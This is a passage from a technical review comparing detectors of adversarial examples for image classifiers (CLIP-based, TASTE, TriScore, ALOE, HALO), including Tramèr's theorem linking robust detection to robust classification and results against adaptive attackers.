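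None of these results comes from a transferred attack. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found LID ineffective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images that they had attacked using another network. This finding matters more than the high white-box figures to a defender facing black-box transfer attacks. It fits the calculation above, in which a transferred perturbation shifts the target's features much less. But it covers only LID and doesn't show that the Mahalanobis detector also fails.

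### Embeddings from a separate network

A defender can also take the embedding from a network that the attacker didn't use. This could be a self-supervised network, which learns from images without labels, or an image-text model such as CLIP, which learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. No gradient then steers the image's embedding towards a wrong class, but the network may not amplify the perturbation. Its embedding moves only if the attack transfers to that network or if the network responds to fine noise in general.

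Krakover and colleagues tested this with CLIP. They wrote ten captions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and measured the cosine similarity between each caption's vector and an image's. They used 200 clean images to find the average and spread of each similarity and the direction in which the ten similarities varied most. An image's score is its position along that direction.

FGSM, DeepFool and other attacks were computed on four classifiers, with $\epsilon = 8/255$ for FGSM. The table compares the AUROC of the CLIP detector with that of a wavelet method, which estimates noise from an image's finest details.

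| Classifier attacked | FGSM, CLIP | FGSM, wavelet | DeepFool, CLIP | DeepFool, wavelet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 99.64 | 99.64 | 77.55 | 50.11 |
| ResNet-34 | 94.70 | 99.58 | 85.64 | 50.02 |
| DeiT-Small | 99.24 | 95.99 | 78.62 | 50.62 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 93.80 | 94.07 | 63.47 | 50.24 |

On FGSM, the wavelet method did about as well as CLIP, so detecting FGSM at this size requires little more than detecting noise. CLIP did better on DeepFool, where the wavelet method performed at chance. Krakover and colleagues attribute CLIP's lower scores on DeepFool and CW to the shape of the perturbations, which follow the edges in the image and look less like noise.

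The main comparison has no random-noise control. One of the captions is "An image with noise", so the detector would probably flag many grainy photographs too. Feature-based detectors trained with noisy images in the normal group have a harder task, so their AUROCs aren't directly comparable with this detector's.

The FGSM column also applies to transfer attacks if the attacked group contains every image the attacker sends. The CLIP detector never uses the target classifier, so an FGSM image computed on ResNet-34 gets the same score whether the attacker sends it to ResNet-34 or to another network. The figures could change if a test counted only the images that fool the new target. They also provide little evidence about attacks at $\epsilon = 0.007$, which is less than a quarter of the perturbation used here.

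Krakover and colleagues relied on some examples of attacks to design the method, although they call it zero-shot, meaning that it needs none. They chose the captions by hand, based on how well they worked on a validation set, and used attacked images to decide how to combine the similarities. The wording mattered, since "A noisy image" failed to separate attacked images from clean ones. The main results for DeiT-Small match the validation results to two decimal places, so they don't appear to come from an independent test.

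Other researchers train the separate network directly on attacks. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes adding small trainable layers and learned prompts to CLIP so it can distinguish clean face images from attacked ones. This again raises the question of how well the detector works on attacks missing from its training data.

An attacker may also use the same public network as the detector. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP as the surrogate for its attack, so the perturbation acts directly on the embedding that a CLIP-based detector would examine. As a possible defence, the paper suggests comparing an image's CLIP embedding with those of slightly blurred or compressed copies and treating a large drop in similarity as a sign of attack.

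## How do the detector families compare in the same test?

Separate papers use different networks, attacks and perturbation sizes, so their results are a poor guide to which kind of detector works best. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues ran many detectors on the same attacked images in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (2024). Kozyra and Reinert, and Gursoy and Mansard, did the same in 2026. All the detectors they compared can be added to a trained classifier without retraining it.

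| | Lorenz and colleagues | Kozyra and Reinert | Gursoy and Mansard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, masked PGD | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack | Ten, including all those on the left |
| Per-pixel limit $\epsilon$ | 8/255 on CIFAR, 4/255 on ImageNet | 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, not stated for ImageNet | 4/255 |
| Networks | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, Swin-T | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, RegNet, ViT-B/16, Swin-T |
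| Attack computed on | The target | The target, presumably | The target |

Masked PGD changes only a small square of the image, but it can change those pixels by any amount. Kozyra and Reinert don't mention a surrogate, so they presumably attacked the target directly, as the others did.

### The 2024 comparison

Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 detectors on attacks that targeted the classifier, not the detector. PGD and DeepFool fooled every network at least 99.8% of the time. FGSM fooled the CIFAR-10 network 59% of the time, Swin-T 75% and ResNet-50 93%.

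Of the 16 detectors, only the Mahalanobis detector and a later variant of it were rated partially robust. No detector that uses only logits or softmax probabilities earned this rating. Neither did nearest neighbours or ViM, although both use the network's features, so measuring distances between features isn't enough. The Mahalanobis distance may have an advantage because it gives extra weight to directions in which clean features hardly vary.

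Lorenz and colleagues describe adversarial examples as perturbed in-distribution data but expect a detector to flag them. Chen and colleagues started from a similar description and concluded that a detector should accept them.

### How TASTE combines density and sensitivity

Kozyra and Reinert's measure of distribution shift, described earlier, depends on the density of the test data, which a defender doesn't know. Their detector, TASTE, avoids this problem by computing a number for each image $x$:

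$$r(x) = \Delta f(x) + \nabla \log p(x) \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

Here $p$ is the density of the training data and $f$ is one of the classifier's outputs. The term $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$ with respect to each pixel value, so it measures the curvature of $f$. Under mild conditions, $r$ averages zero over images drawn from $p$. Over images from another distribution, its average equals the measure of shift.

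Suppose an input has two values, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, and the output is $f = x_2 - x_1$. Then $\Delta f = 0$, $\nabla f = (-1, 1)$ and $\nabla \log p = (-x_1, -x_2)$, so $r = x_1 - x_2$. Shifting every input by $(5, 5)$ leaves the average of $r$ at zero, while shifting every input by $(5, -5)$ raises it to 10. The two shifts make the inputs equally unlikely under $p$, but only the second changes the output.

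For image classifiers, $f$ is the softmax probability of the predicted class, and a diffusion model estimates $\nabla \log p$. This gradient points roughly towards a denoised version of the image, so the dot product estimates how fast $f$ would change if we began to remove the noise. If the predicted class depends on an adversarial perturbation, $f$ should change quickly.

Computing $\Delta f$ is too slow on ImageNet, so Kozyra and Reinert use only the dot product there. An extended version of the detector computes it for all 1,000 classes. The probabilities add up to 1, so these dot products always add up to zero. The detector therefore sums only the 50 largest and the 50 smallest.

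On CIFAR-10, omitting $\Delta f$ raised the average AUROC on attacked images only slightly, from 61.4% to 62.6%. Using only the length of the density gradient, and ignoring the classifier, lowered it to 53.4%, so the classifier's sensitivity adds useful information.

### TASTE on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The table shows AUROCs on ImageNet in percent. The ordinary outliers come from five datasets, including SVHN and LSUN.

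| Detector | Attacked images | Ordinary outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 22.4 | 89.7 |
| Softmax confidence | 25.4 | 86.6 |
| ViM | 37.6 | 94.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.0 | 91.8 |
| ODIN | 64.8 | 83.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 67.9 | 92.6 |
| TASTE | 74.2 | 68.2 |
| TASTE, extended | 77.4 | 84.9 |
| SCOPED | 78.7 | 47.9 |

A detector with a high AUROC on ordinary outliers can have a low one on attacked images. ViM was the best detector of ordinary outliers, but it rated most attacked images as more normal than clean ones. SCOPED, which uses a diffusion model and ignores the classifier, was best on attacked images and near chance on ordinary outliers. It may have responded to the fine noise that attacks add, which a photograph of an unfamiliar scene needn't contain. The Mahalanobis detector did fairly well on both, which fits the 2024 rating.

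The ImageNet figures are averages over all the attacks. Kozyra and Reinert report separate results for each attack only on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Softmax | Energy | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | TASTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 4/255 | 62.5 | 60.4 | 56.7 | 61.7 | 62.7 | 48.7 |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 60.8 | 60.3 | 51.5 | 63.4 | 63.9 | 49.5 |
| PGD, 2/255 | 58.4 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 59.4 | 58.1 | 43.3 |
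| PGD, 4/255 | 36.1 | 35.5 | 55.4 | 51.6 | 44.2 | 50.2 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 47.7 | 58.3 | 32.5 | 75.8 |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 50.2 | 49.0 | 53.9 | 54.5 | 52.8 | 47.9 |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 28.4 | 28.9 | 48.5 | 50.5 | 38.4 | 65.4 |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 15.6 | 16.8 | 33.2 | 72.1 | 43.4 | 86.1 |

TASTE's high average on CIFAR-10 comes from the larger iterative attacks. On FGSM it performed at chance, worse than the other five detectors, so its average is misleading for a defender who expects FGSM.

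Increasing $\epsilon$ from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered softmax confidence's AUROC under PGD by 45 points and raised TASTE's by 32. A larger $\epsilon$ lets PGD raise the network's confidence in the wrong label, but it also makes the image less typical of the training data, which helps TASTE detect it. Doubling $\epsilon$ for FGSM barely changed either score. At 2/255, which is close to the 0.007 used in the 2018 experiment, no detector in the table exceeded 60% on either iterative attack.

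Kozyra and Reinert also tested ordinary image corruptions. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 63.4% and nearest neighbours 64.6%, slightly higher than on FGSM images at 4/255. The noise came in five strengths that weren't matched to the size of the attack, so this isn't a proper control. But the results don't suggest that these detectors respond to FGSM in particular.

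### How TriScore works

Gursoy and Mansard assume that an attack may evade one warning signal but is less likely to evade several at once, so their detector, TriScore, computes three.

To compute its energy signal, TriScore subtracts from each logit its average over clean images, because some classes tend to receive high logits whatever the image shows. It then applies the usual energy score.

The boundary signal estimates how far the image's features are from a point where the predicted class would lose its lead. Let $m$ be the highest logit minus the average of the next four, and let $h$ be the features in a late layer. The estimated distance is

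$$d = \frac{|m|}{\|\nabla_h m\|}$$

If the lead is 2, a change in the features of about 0.5 would remove it when the gradient has length 4, and a change of about 2 would when the gradient has length 1. Softmax confidence can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure how quickly the lead shrinks as the features change.

The consistency signal compares the classifier's probabilities for the image with its probabilities for a mirrored copy and a slightly cropped copy. A perturbation may depend on exact pixel positions and so lose some of its effect when the pixels move.

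TriScore then converts each signal to standard deviations from its average on clean images and gives more weight to any signal above its threshold. The threshold is the 90th percentile of clean images for energy and the 70th for the other two signals. Signal $j$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{r_j/0.6}$, where $r_j$ is the amount by which it exceeds its threshold.

Suppose the energy, boundary and consistency signals are 0.5, 2.5 and 0.8, with thresholds of 1.3, 0.5 and 0.5. The boundary signal gets about 91% of the weight, and the combined score is 2.3. A plain average would be only 1.3, because the two normal signals would dilute the unusual one.

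### TriScore and 15 other detectors

The 15 existing detectors had average AUROCs between 47% and 71% over the ten attacks, depending on the detector and the network. TriScore's averages ranged from 62% to 72%. It had the highest average on every network, but its lead over the next-best detector was only 0.5 to 1.7 points.

These results look worse when measured by detection rate. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, TriScore flagged 13.2% of the attacked images on ResNet-50, 10.5% on RegNet, 6.8% on Swin-T and 6.4% on ViT-B/16. On Swin-T and ViT-B/16, it flagged attacked images only slightly more often than clean ones.

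Detectors that rely on features had the largest drops in score from ordinary outliers to adversarial examples. ViM, nearest neighbours and CADRef, which compares an image's features with the average for the predicted class, each dropped 26 to 28 points. TriScore dropped about 17 points, but seven of the existing detectors did better than it on ordinary outliers.

Much of TriScore's advantage probably comes from combining detectors, rather than from the particular detectors it combines. Gursoy and Mansard also combined softmax confidence, nearest neighbours and GEN, which measures how evenly the softmax probabilities are spread. This combination averaged 66.8% across the four networks, compared with 65.8% for TriScore. The comparison slightly favours the combination, because they reported the best of three ways of merging the scores. Unlike TriScore, the combination also needs a stored copy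 of the training features.

The FGSM results differ from the averages over all attacks. The table shows AUROCs for eight of the 16 detectors, in percent:

| Detector | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 71.9 | 72.7 | 67.0 | 70.5 | 70.6 |
| TriScore | 71.2 | 72.1 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 69.9 |
| Energy | 73.5 | 73.3 | 64.2 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Softmax confidence | 70.9 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 64.1 | 65.5 |
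| CADRef | 73.6 | 59.0 | 60.2 | 67.9 | 65.2 |
| ODIN | 69.4 | 67.7 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 64.0 |
| ViM | 68.1 | 59.1 | 57.0 | 68.5 | 63.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 63.5 | 61.0 |

GEN, a simple score computed from the classifier's output, did slightly better than TriScore on average. TriScore had the highest AUROC of all 16 detectors only on ViT-B/16. Detectors that use the output generally did better than those that measure distances between features, but the differences between networks were often larger than those between families. GradNorm, a gradient-based detector not shown in the table, scored 72.4% on ResNet-50 and 47.0% on RegNet.

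None of these detectors would be practical for catching nearly all FGSM images. On every network, a detector that caught 95% of them also flagged at least 72% of clean images.

### Why do the two 2026 papers disagree?

Both 2026 papers tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but their average AUROCs on attacked images are very different:

| Detector | Kozyra and Reinert | Gursoy and Mansard |
|---|---|---|
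| Softmax confidence | 25.4 | 59.6 |
| Energy | 22.4 | 54.6 |
| PRO | 27.1 | 60.4 |
| ViM | 37.6 | 56.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.0 | 58.0 |
| ODIN | 64.8 | 47.8 |

The choice of attacks doesn't seem to explain the gap. Gursoy and Mansard included DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which tend to leave the network with low confidence in its label. But if we keep only the three kinds of attack that Kozyra and Reinert used, softmax confidence still averages 62.6% in Gursoy and Mansard's test, which makes the gap slightly wider.

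A larger $\epsilon$ could explain part of the gap. On CIFAR-10, larger PGD perturbations sharply reduced the AUROC of softmax confidence, and Kozyra and Reinert may also have used perturbations above 4/255 on ImageNet. But even at 4/255, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 36.1% under PGD in their CIFAR-10 test, compared with 57.4% in Gursoy and Mansard's ImageNet test. The dataset and network also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference.

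The ResNet-50 weights are probably not the reason. Kozyra and Reinert used the older of two standard sets, which labels about 76% of ImageNet test images correctly. Gursoy and Mansard's network labelled 1,512 of 2,000 clean images (75.6%) correctly, so it probably used the same set.

The remaining possible explanation is that the teams implemented the attacks and detectors differently. PRO, which looks for a small change that makes the input look as normal as possible, had an AUROC on ordinary outliers of 35.8% in Kozyra and Reinert's ImageNet test and 81.0% in Gursoy and Mansard's. The outliers came from different datasets, but a published detector shouldn't do much worse than chance on ordinary outliers, so the two teams may have implemented or configured PRO differently.

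Gursoy and Mansard's results for PGD on Swin-T also conflict with each other. In their main test, TriScore's AUROC was 62.9%. They ran PGD again with the same $\epsilon$ as a baseline for their adaptive attack, and only 16.3% of the images were both misclassified and undetected at a false rejection rate of 5%. PGD at this size fooled Swin-T almost every time in the 2024 comparison. If it worked as well here, TriScore must have detected over 80% of the images, which would imply an AUROC of at least 79%. Gursoy and Mansard don't explain the difference. The two sets of PGD images may have differed in strength, perhaps because of how the software generated or stored them.

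The two papers' results are much closer on FGSM. At 4/255, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 62.5% in Kozyra and Reinert's CIFAR-10 test and averaged 65.5% in Gursoy and Mansard's ImageNet test. Nearest neighbours scored 62.7% and 61.0% respectively. Most of the difference between the papers' results therefore seems to come from iterative attacks.

### Why was the 2018 result so much higher?

Shalev and colleagues' 2018 softmax ensemble had an AUROC of about 89% on transferred FGSM images, while Chen and colleagues' nine detectors flagged few images in a white-box test at 1/255. These results are easier to compare as detection rates at a false rejection rate of 5%. The ensemble caught about 43% of attacked images, Chen and colleagues' detectors caught between 0.06% and 13%, and TriScore, also in a white-box test, caught between 6% and 13%. The two white-box results are similar, and the detection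 rate in the transfer experiment was higher.

The attack method probably accounts for part of the difference, since Chen and colleagues used PGD while Shalev and colleagues used FGSM. In Gursoy and Mansard's ResNet-50 test, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 70.9% on FGSM but only 57.4% on PGD at the same $\epsilon$. The CIFAR-10 results show the same pattern at 4/255 and above.

But FGSM alone doesn't explain an AUROC of 89%. In Gursoy and Mansard's test, the highest AUROC on FGSM was 74.5%, even with perturbations more than twice as large as in the 2018 experiment.

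Transfer may explain some of the remaining gap, since a perturbation computed on another network often leaves the target's confidence low. But none of these experiments changed only the network used to compute the attack, so this explanation is untested.

The choice of attacked images could matter as much. Shalev and colleagues may have kept only the images that fooled a classifier. If their 2018 test group consisted mostly of errors, a high AUROC would be unsurprising, because softmax confidence is fairly good at finding errors even on unattacked images. In Gursoy and Mansard's test on clean images, its AUROC for separating misclassified images from correctly classified ones was 77.5% on ResNet-50 and 83.9% on RegNet.

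### Do the results apply to transferred FGSM images?

None of the three comparisons reports results for transferred images. The only clearly black-box attack that Gursoy and Mansard ran separately is Square, which queries the target repeatedly without using a surrogate. FGSM accounted for one of the four attacks in the 2024 comparison, two of the ten in the CIFAR-10 test and one of the ten in the TriScore test, so the overall averages mostly reflect other attacks.

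Like the CLIP detector, SCOPED never uses the target classifier, so its results on FGSM should carry over to transferred images. But Kozyra and Reinert don't report its FGSM results separately from those on the other attacks.

For detectors that use the target's output or features, the white-box figures could overstate or understate performance on black-box examples. FGSM fooled ResNet-50 93% of the time in the 2024 white-box test, far more often than transferred FGSM images fooled other networks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Transferred images that fail to fool the target would probably lower the AUROC for the full set, but those that succeed may be easier to detect than white-box examples because they often land near the target's decision boundary.

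## Is detection still easier when the attacker knows the detector?

The attacks in those comparisons targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knows the detector can look for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Detection is then still easier than correct classification, but only by a limited amount, because Tramèr's theorem, mentioned earlier, shows how to turn a detector robust at distance $\epsilon$ into a slow classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$.

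### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Suppose that a classifier with a detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on a clean image $x$ with label $y$. It labels $x$ correctly, and it either labels as $y$ or refuses every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Tramèr uses this system to build a second classifier that never refuses. Given an image $\hat{x}$, which may be attacked, the new classifier works as follows:

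1. Run the original system on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

The new classifier gives the label $y$ to every $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. If the system accepts $\hat{x}$ in step 1, the label must be $y$, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the system refuses $\hat{x}$, the search in step 2 can't come back empty, because the clean image $x$ is itself within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the system accepts it. The search may find some other accepted image $x'$ first. By the triangle inequality,

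$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

Within $\epsilon$ of $x$, the system only ever answers $y$ or refuses. It accepted $x'$, so the label of $x'$ is $y$.

The new classifier is therefore robust at $\epsilon/2$ on every image where the original system is robust at $\epsilon$, so its robust risk at $\epsilon/2$ is no higher than the system's robust risk with detection at $\epsilon$. It is also at least as accurate on clean images, because it copies every label the system gives.

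For example, let $\epsilon$ be eight brightness steps, and suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a truck by up to four steps per pixel value. The search covers every image within four steps of the attacked one. These images include the original photograph, and all of them are within eight steps of it. If the attacker had used six steps, a four-step search might miss the original. A six-step search would include it but could also reach images 12 steps from the original, where the system might accept a wrong label.

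Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so the receiver can detect or correct errors. A code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many, because its valid messages must be far apart.

### The converse

A classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ on $x$ can also be turned into a robust detector. The detector uses the CPR rule described earlier, which refuses any image within $\epsilon/2$ of an image that the classifier labels differently.

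To see that this detector is robust at $\epsilon$, suppose it accepts an attacked image $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The midpoint between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The midpoint has the same label as $\hat{x}$, since otherwise the detector would have rejected $\hat{x}$. It also has the label $y$, since the classifier is robust at $\epsilon/2$ on $x$. The label of $\hat{x}$ is therefore $y$.

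Unlike the first direction, this one lowers accuracy on clean images to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector rejects any clean image within $\epsilon/2$ of a decision boundary. The best CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr cites had about 79% accuracy under attacks of size 4/255. The resulting detector would be robust at 8/255 on the same 79% of images, but it would label only 79% of clean images correctly.

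### How much does the computing cost matter?

An exact search in step 2 would take far too long. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to four brightness steps in either direction, it has nine possible settings, which makes about $10^{2931}$ images to search. A gradient-based search would be faster but might miss the accepted images. The proof therefore does not rule out that people could build a practical robust detector but not a practical classifier of matching robustness.

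Tramèr argues that such a detector would still be surprising. The new classifier needs no training data beyond the detector's, and it needs extra computing time only when it labels an image. As far as researchers know, lack of data limits robustness more than lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the remaining errors are failures to generalize to new images. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody has shown that more computing time couldn't help. His conclusion about practical detectors depends on lack of data being the main limit, which is a judgement about current methods and not part of the theorem.

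Some known limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. If no classifier with a given clean accuracy can have a robust risk below some level at distance $\epsilon$, then no detector with that clean accuracy can have a robust risk below that level at $2\epsilon$. (Tramèr's text puts the limit at $\epsilon/2$, but his theorem only supports $2\epsilon$.) Proofs that a robust classifier would take too long to compute don't carry over, because the method for turning a detector into a classifier may itself take that long.

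### Checking published claims

The theorem gives a quick way to check whether a new detector's results are plausible, by comparing its claimed robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ with that of the best known classifier at $\epsilon/2$. If the detector's figure is much higher, either its developers have made an unrecognized breakthrough in robust classification or they tested it with attacks that were too weak.

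Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. When a paper gave only detection results, he estimated the robust risk by adding the false rejection rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56% for perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4. The best classifier he knew of reached 10% at a length of 2.

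Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known. The table shows four that appeared earlier.

| Detector | Dataset | Perturbation limit | Implied robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5 per pixel | At least 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | Euclidean length 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
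| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | At least 81% | 59% |

Most of the papers tested a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case, so these comparisons don't show that anyone misreported a result. Lee and colleagues' detector may well have detected the attacks it was tested on, but the gap between 81% and 59% suggests that a better attack would have evaded it.

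Certified defences avoid this problem because they come with a proof that no attack within the limit can succeed. In Tramèr's comparison, the best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. With both limits doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. In both cases, the detector handled perturbations about twice as large as the classifier did at similar accuracy, which is the advantage the theorem allows.

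### Why the theorem doesn't apply to a fixed transferred attack

The proof assumes that the system gives no wrong label anywhere within $\epsilon$ of the clean image, but a test with transferred FGSM images checks only one perturbed image per clean image. Even if a detector flags every image in the test, a search that starts from a flagged image may find an accepted image that the test did not include, and its label could be wrong.

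A detector can therefore catch nearly all transferred FGSM images without implying any progress in robust classification. The wavelet method in Krakover and colleagues' comparison detected FGSM very well by measuring noise. The theorem is consistent with that result, but it is a reason to doubt the inference that the detector would also stop an attacker who chose the perturbation freely.

Shalev and colleagues' 2018 word-embedding result would pass Tramèr's test even as a worst-case claim. Their detector missed about 57% of attacked images at a 5% false rejection rate, so Tramèr's formula would give it a robust accuracy below 38% at about 2/255. The best ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of 55% at 1/255.

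### What happened when attackers knew the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- An attacker with zero knowledge attacks the classifier and is unaware of the detector.
- An attacker with limited knowledge knows what kind of detector is in use and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have its parameters or the exact training data.
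- An attacker with perfect knowledge also has the detector's parameters.

When the attacker knew nothing about the detector but used a stronger attack, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers had believed. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector defeated all ten. Against this attacker, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner report that attackers who didn't know the detector's parameters could also defeat these methods.

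On MNIST, the outlier class that Grosse and colleagues added to their classifier worked far better against an attacker who didn't know about it. It caught 98.5% of the images from a strong attack by such an attacker, and the classifier labelled about half of the rest correctly. An attacker with perfect knowledge succeeded every time and had to increase the average perturbation length only from 2.05 to 2.26. CIFAR-10 was harder to defend even against an unaware attacker, because catching 70% of the attacks meant rejecting 40% of clean images.

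Detectors designed for ordinary outliers failed in a similar way. When Chen and colleagues attacked both groups in the outlier test described earlier, softmax confidence failed, and so did Outlier Exposure with ODIN, whose AUROC fell from 98.55% to 34.29% after a change of one brightness step per pixel value. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the share of outliers accepted by Outlier Exposure with ODIN rose from 4% to 99%.

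More recent papers are often more careful about what they claim. Gursoy and Mansard describe their attacks as non-adaptive and claim an advantage for TriScore only under those conditions, so their results are not evidence that TriScore would resist an attacker who knows the detector.

### Training against attacks on the detector

These failures concern detectors whose developers hadn't prepared them for an informed attacker. Chen and colleagues proposed including such an attacker in training. Their method, ALOE, chooses the network's parameters $\theta$ by solving

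$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log F_\theta(x+\delta)_y\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log F_\theta(x'+\delta)_i\Big]$$

Here $F_\theta(x)_i$ is the probability the network gives to class $i$, $x$ is a training image with label $y$, and $x'$ is an outlier from a large collection of web images. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5.

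In each training step, PGD first perturbs the training images to make their correct labels less probable, and perturbs the outliers to make the network more confident about them. The step then moves the network's parameters in the direction that undoes both effects. With ten classes, an outlier given a probability of 0.1 for every class has a loss of 2.30. If PGD raises one class to 0.91 and leaves the others at 0.01, the loss rises to 4.15, and training then pushes the network back towards uniform probabilities for that perturbed outlier. After training, a threshold on confidence serves as the detector.

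ALOE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 98.34% without an attack and 91.26% with one, again at 1/255. Training on outliers and perturbing them both helped. Adversarial training on the CIFAR-10 images alone gave 66.73% under attack, and adding unperturbed outliers raised this to 78.39%. But even with an AUROC of 91.26%, ALOE accepted 54% of attacked outliers at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

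Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly on CIFAR-10, from 94.08% to 93.89%. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 75.26% to 71.62%, and the AUROC under attack was only 61.20%. Larger perturbations also reduced the benefit. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 83.26% with a perturbation limit of 2/255 and 75.52% with a limit of 4/255.

Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, trained for perturbations of 8/255. ALOE trains only on perturbed images, whereas HALO trains on clean ones and adds a penalty if a perturbation changes the network's output. For a training image and an outlier, the losses are

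$$\ell_{\text{in}} = \text{CE}(F(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta} \text{KL}(F(x), F(x+\delta)) + \gamma\, \text{CE}(F(\tilde{x}), \tilde{y})$$

$$\ell_{\text{out}} = \text{KL}(F(x'), U) + \beta \max_{\delta} \text{KL}(F(x'), F(x'+\delta))$$

CE is the usual classification loss, $U$ is the uniform distribution, and KL measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. The total loss is $\ell_{\text{in}}$ plus $\eta$ times $\ell_{\text{out}}$. Because each goal has its own term, the developer can give more weight to clean performance or to robustness.

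The term with $\gamma$ uses a "helper" example with twice the perturbation, $\tilde{x} = x + 2\delta$. Its label $\tilde{y}$ is the label an ordinary network predicts for $x + \delta$. This discourages the network being trained from keeping its prediction constant far beyond $\epsilon$, which would reduce accuracy on clean images.

The table shows AUROCs in percent with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, averaged over the six sets of outliers in the HALO paper. The attacks used 40 steps of PGD at 8/255 and targeted each detector.

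| Method | No attack | CIFAR-10 images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ALOE | 76.5 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 35.9 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 |

HALO lowered AUROC by about five points when there was no attack and raised it by a large amount when there was one. But when the attacker could change both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, HALO still ranked more than a third of the pairs wrongly. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, no method in the paper had an AUROC above 50% under that attack.

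HALO traded some classification accuracy for robustness. Raising $\eta$ improved the AUROC but slightly lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked images, and lowering $\beta$ improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also used a small two-dimensional example to show that robust classification doesn't guarantee robust detection. A network trained on attacked in-distribution points classified all of them correctly but still accepted some perturbed outliers.

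Perturbing only the outliers lowers accuracy less. Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, 2025) took about 10,000 artificial outliers from a generative network and moved each pixel one step in the direction that made the outlier look more normal by its energy score. They then trained the classifier to be uncertain about these perturbed outliers. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.5% to 74.8% on CIFAR-100.

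The method improved the detection of ordinary outliers, but random noise alone produced much of that gain. On CIFAR-10, the energy detector's AUROC was 93.8% with plain outliers, 96.6% with random noise added to them and 96.8% with the adversarial step. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 84.4%, 91.1% and 93.7%, so the adversarial step helped more there.

The evidence for robustness is weaker because Botschen and colleagues attacked the detector only with a single FGSM step, the kind of perturbation they had used in training, and only on outliers. They had also tried perturbing in-distribution images during training but dropped this because it made performance significantly worse, so the method has no specific protection against an attacker trying to make the detector reject normal images.

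### Should the detector accept or flag an attacked image?

The robustness figures for ALOE and HALO measure whether a detector accepts attacked in-distribution images and rejects attacked outliers, as Chen and colleagues' definition requires. They don't measure how well it catches adversarial examples. A detector that flagged every perturbed image would catch every attack in Shalev and colleagues' sense, but it would fail the in-distribution half of the ALOE test.

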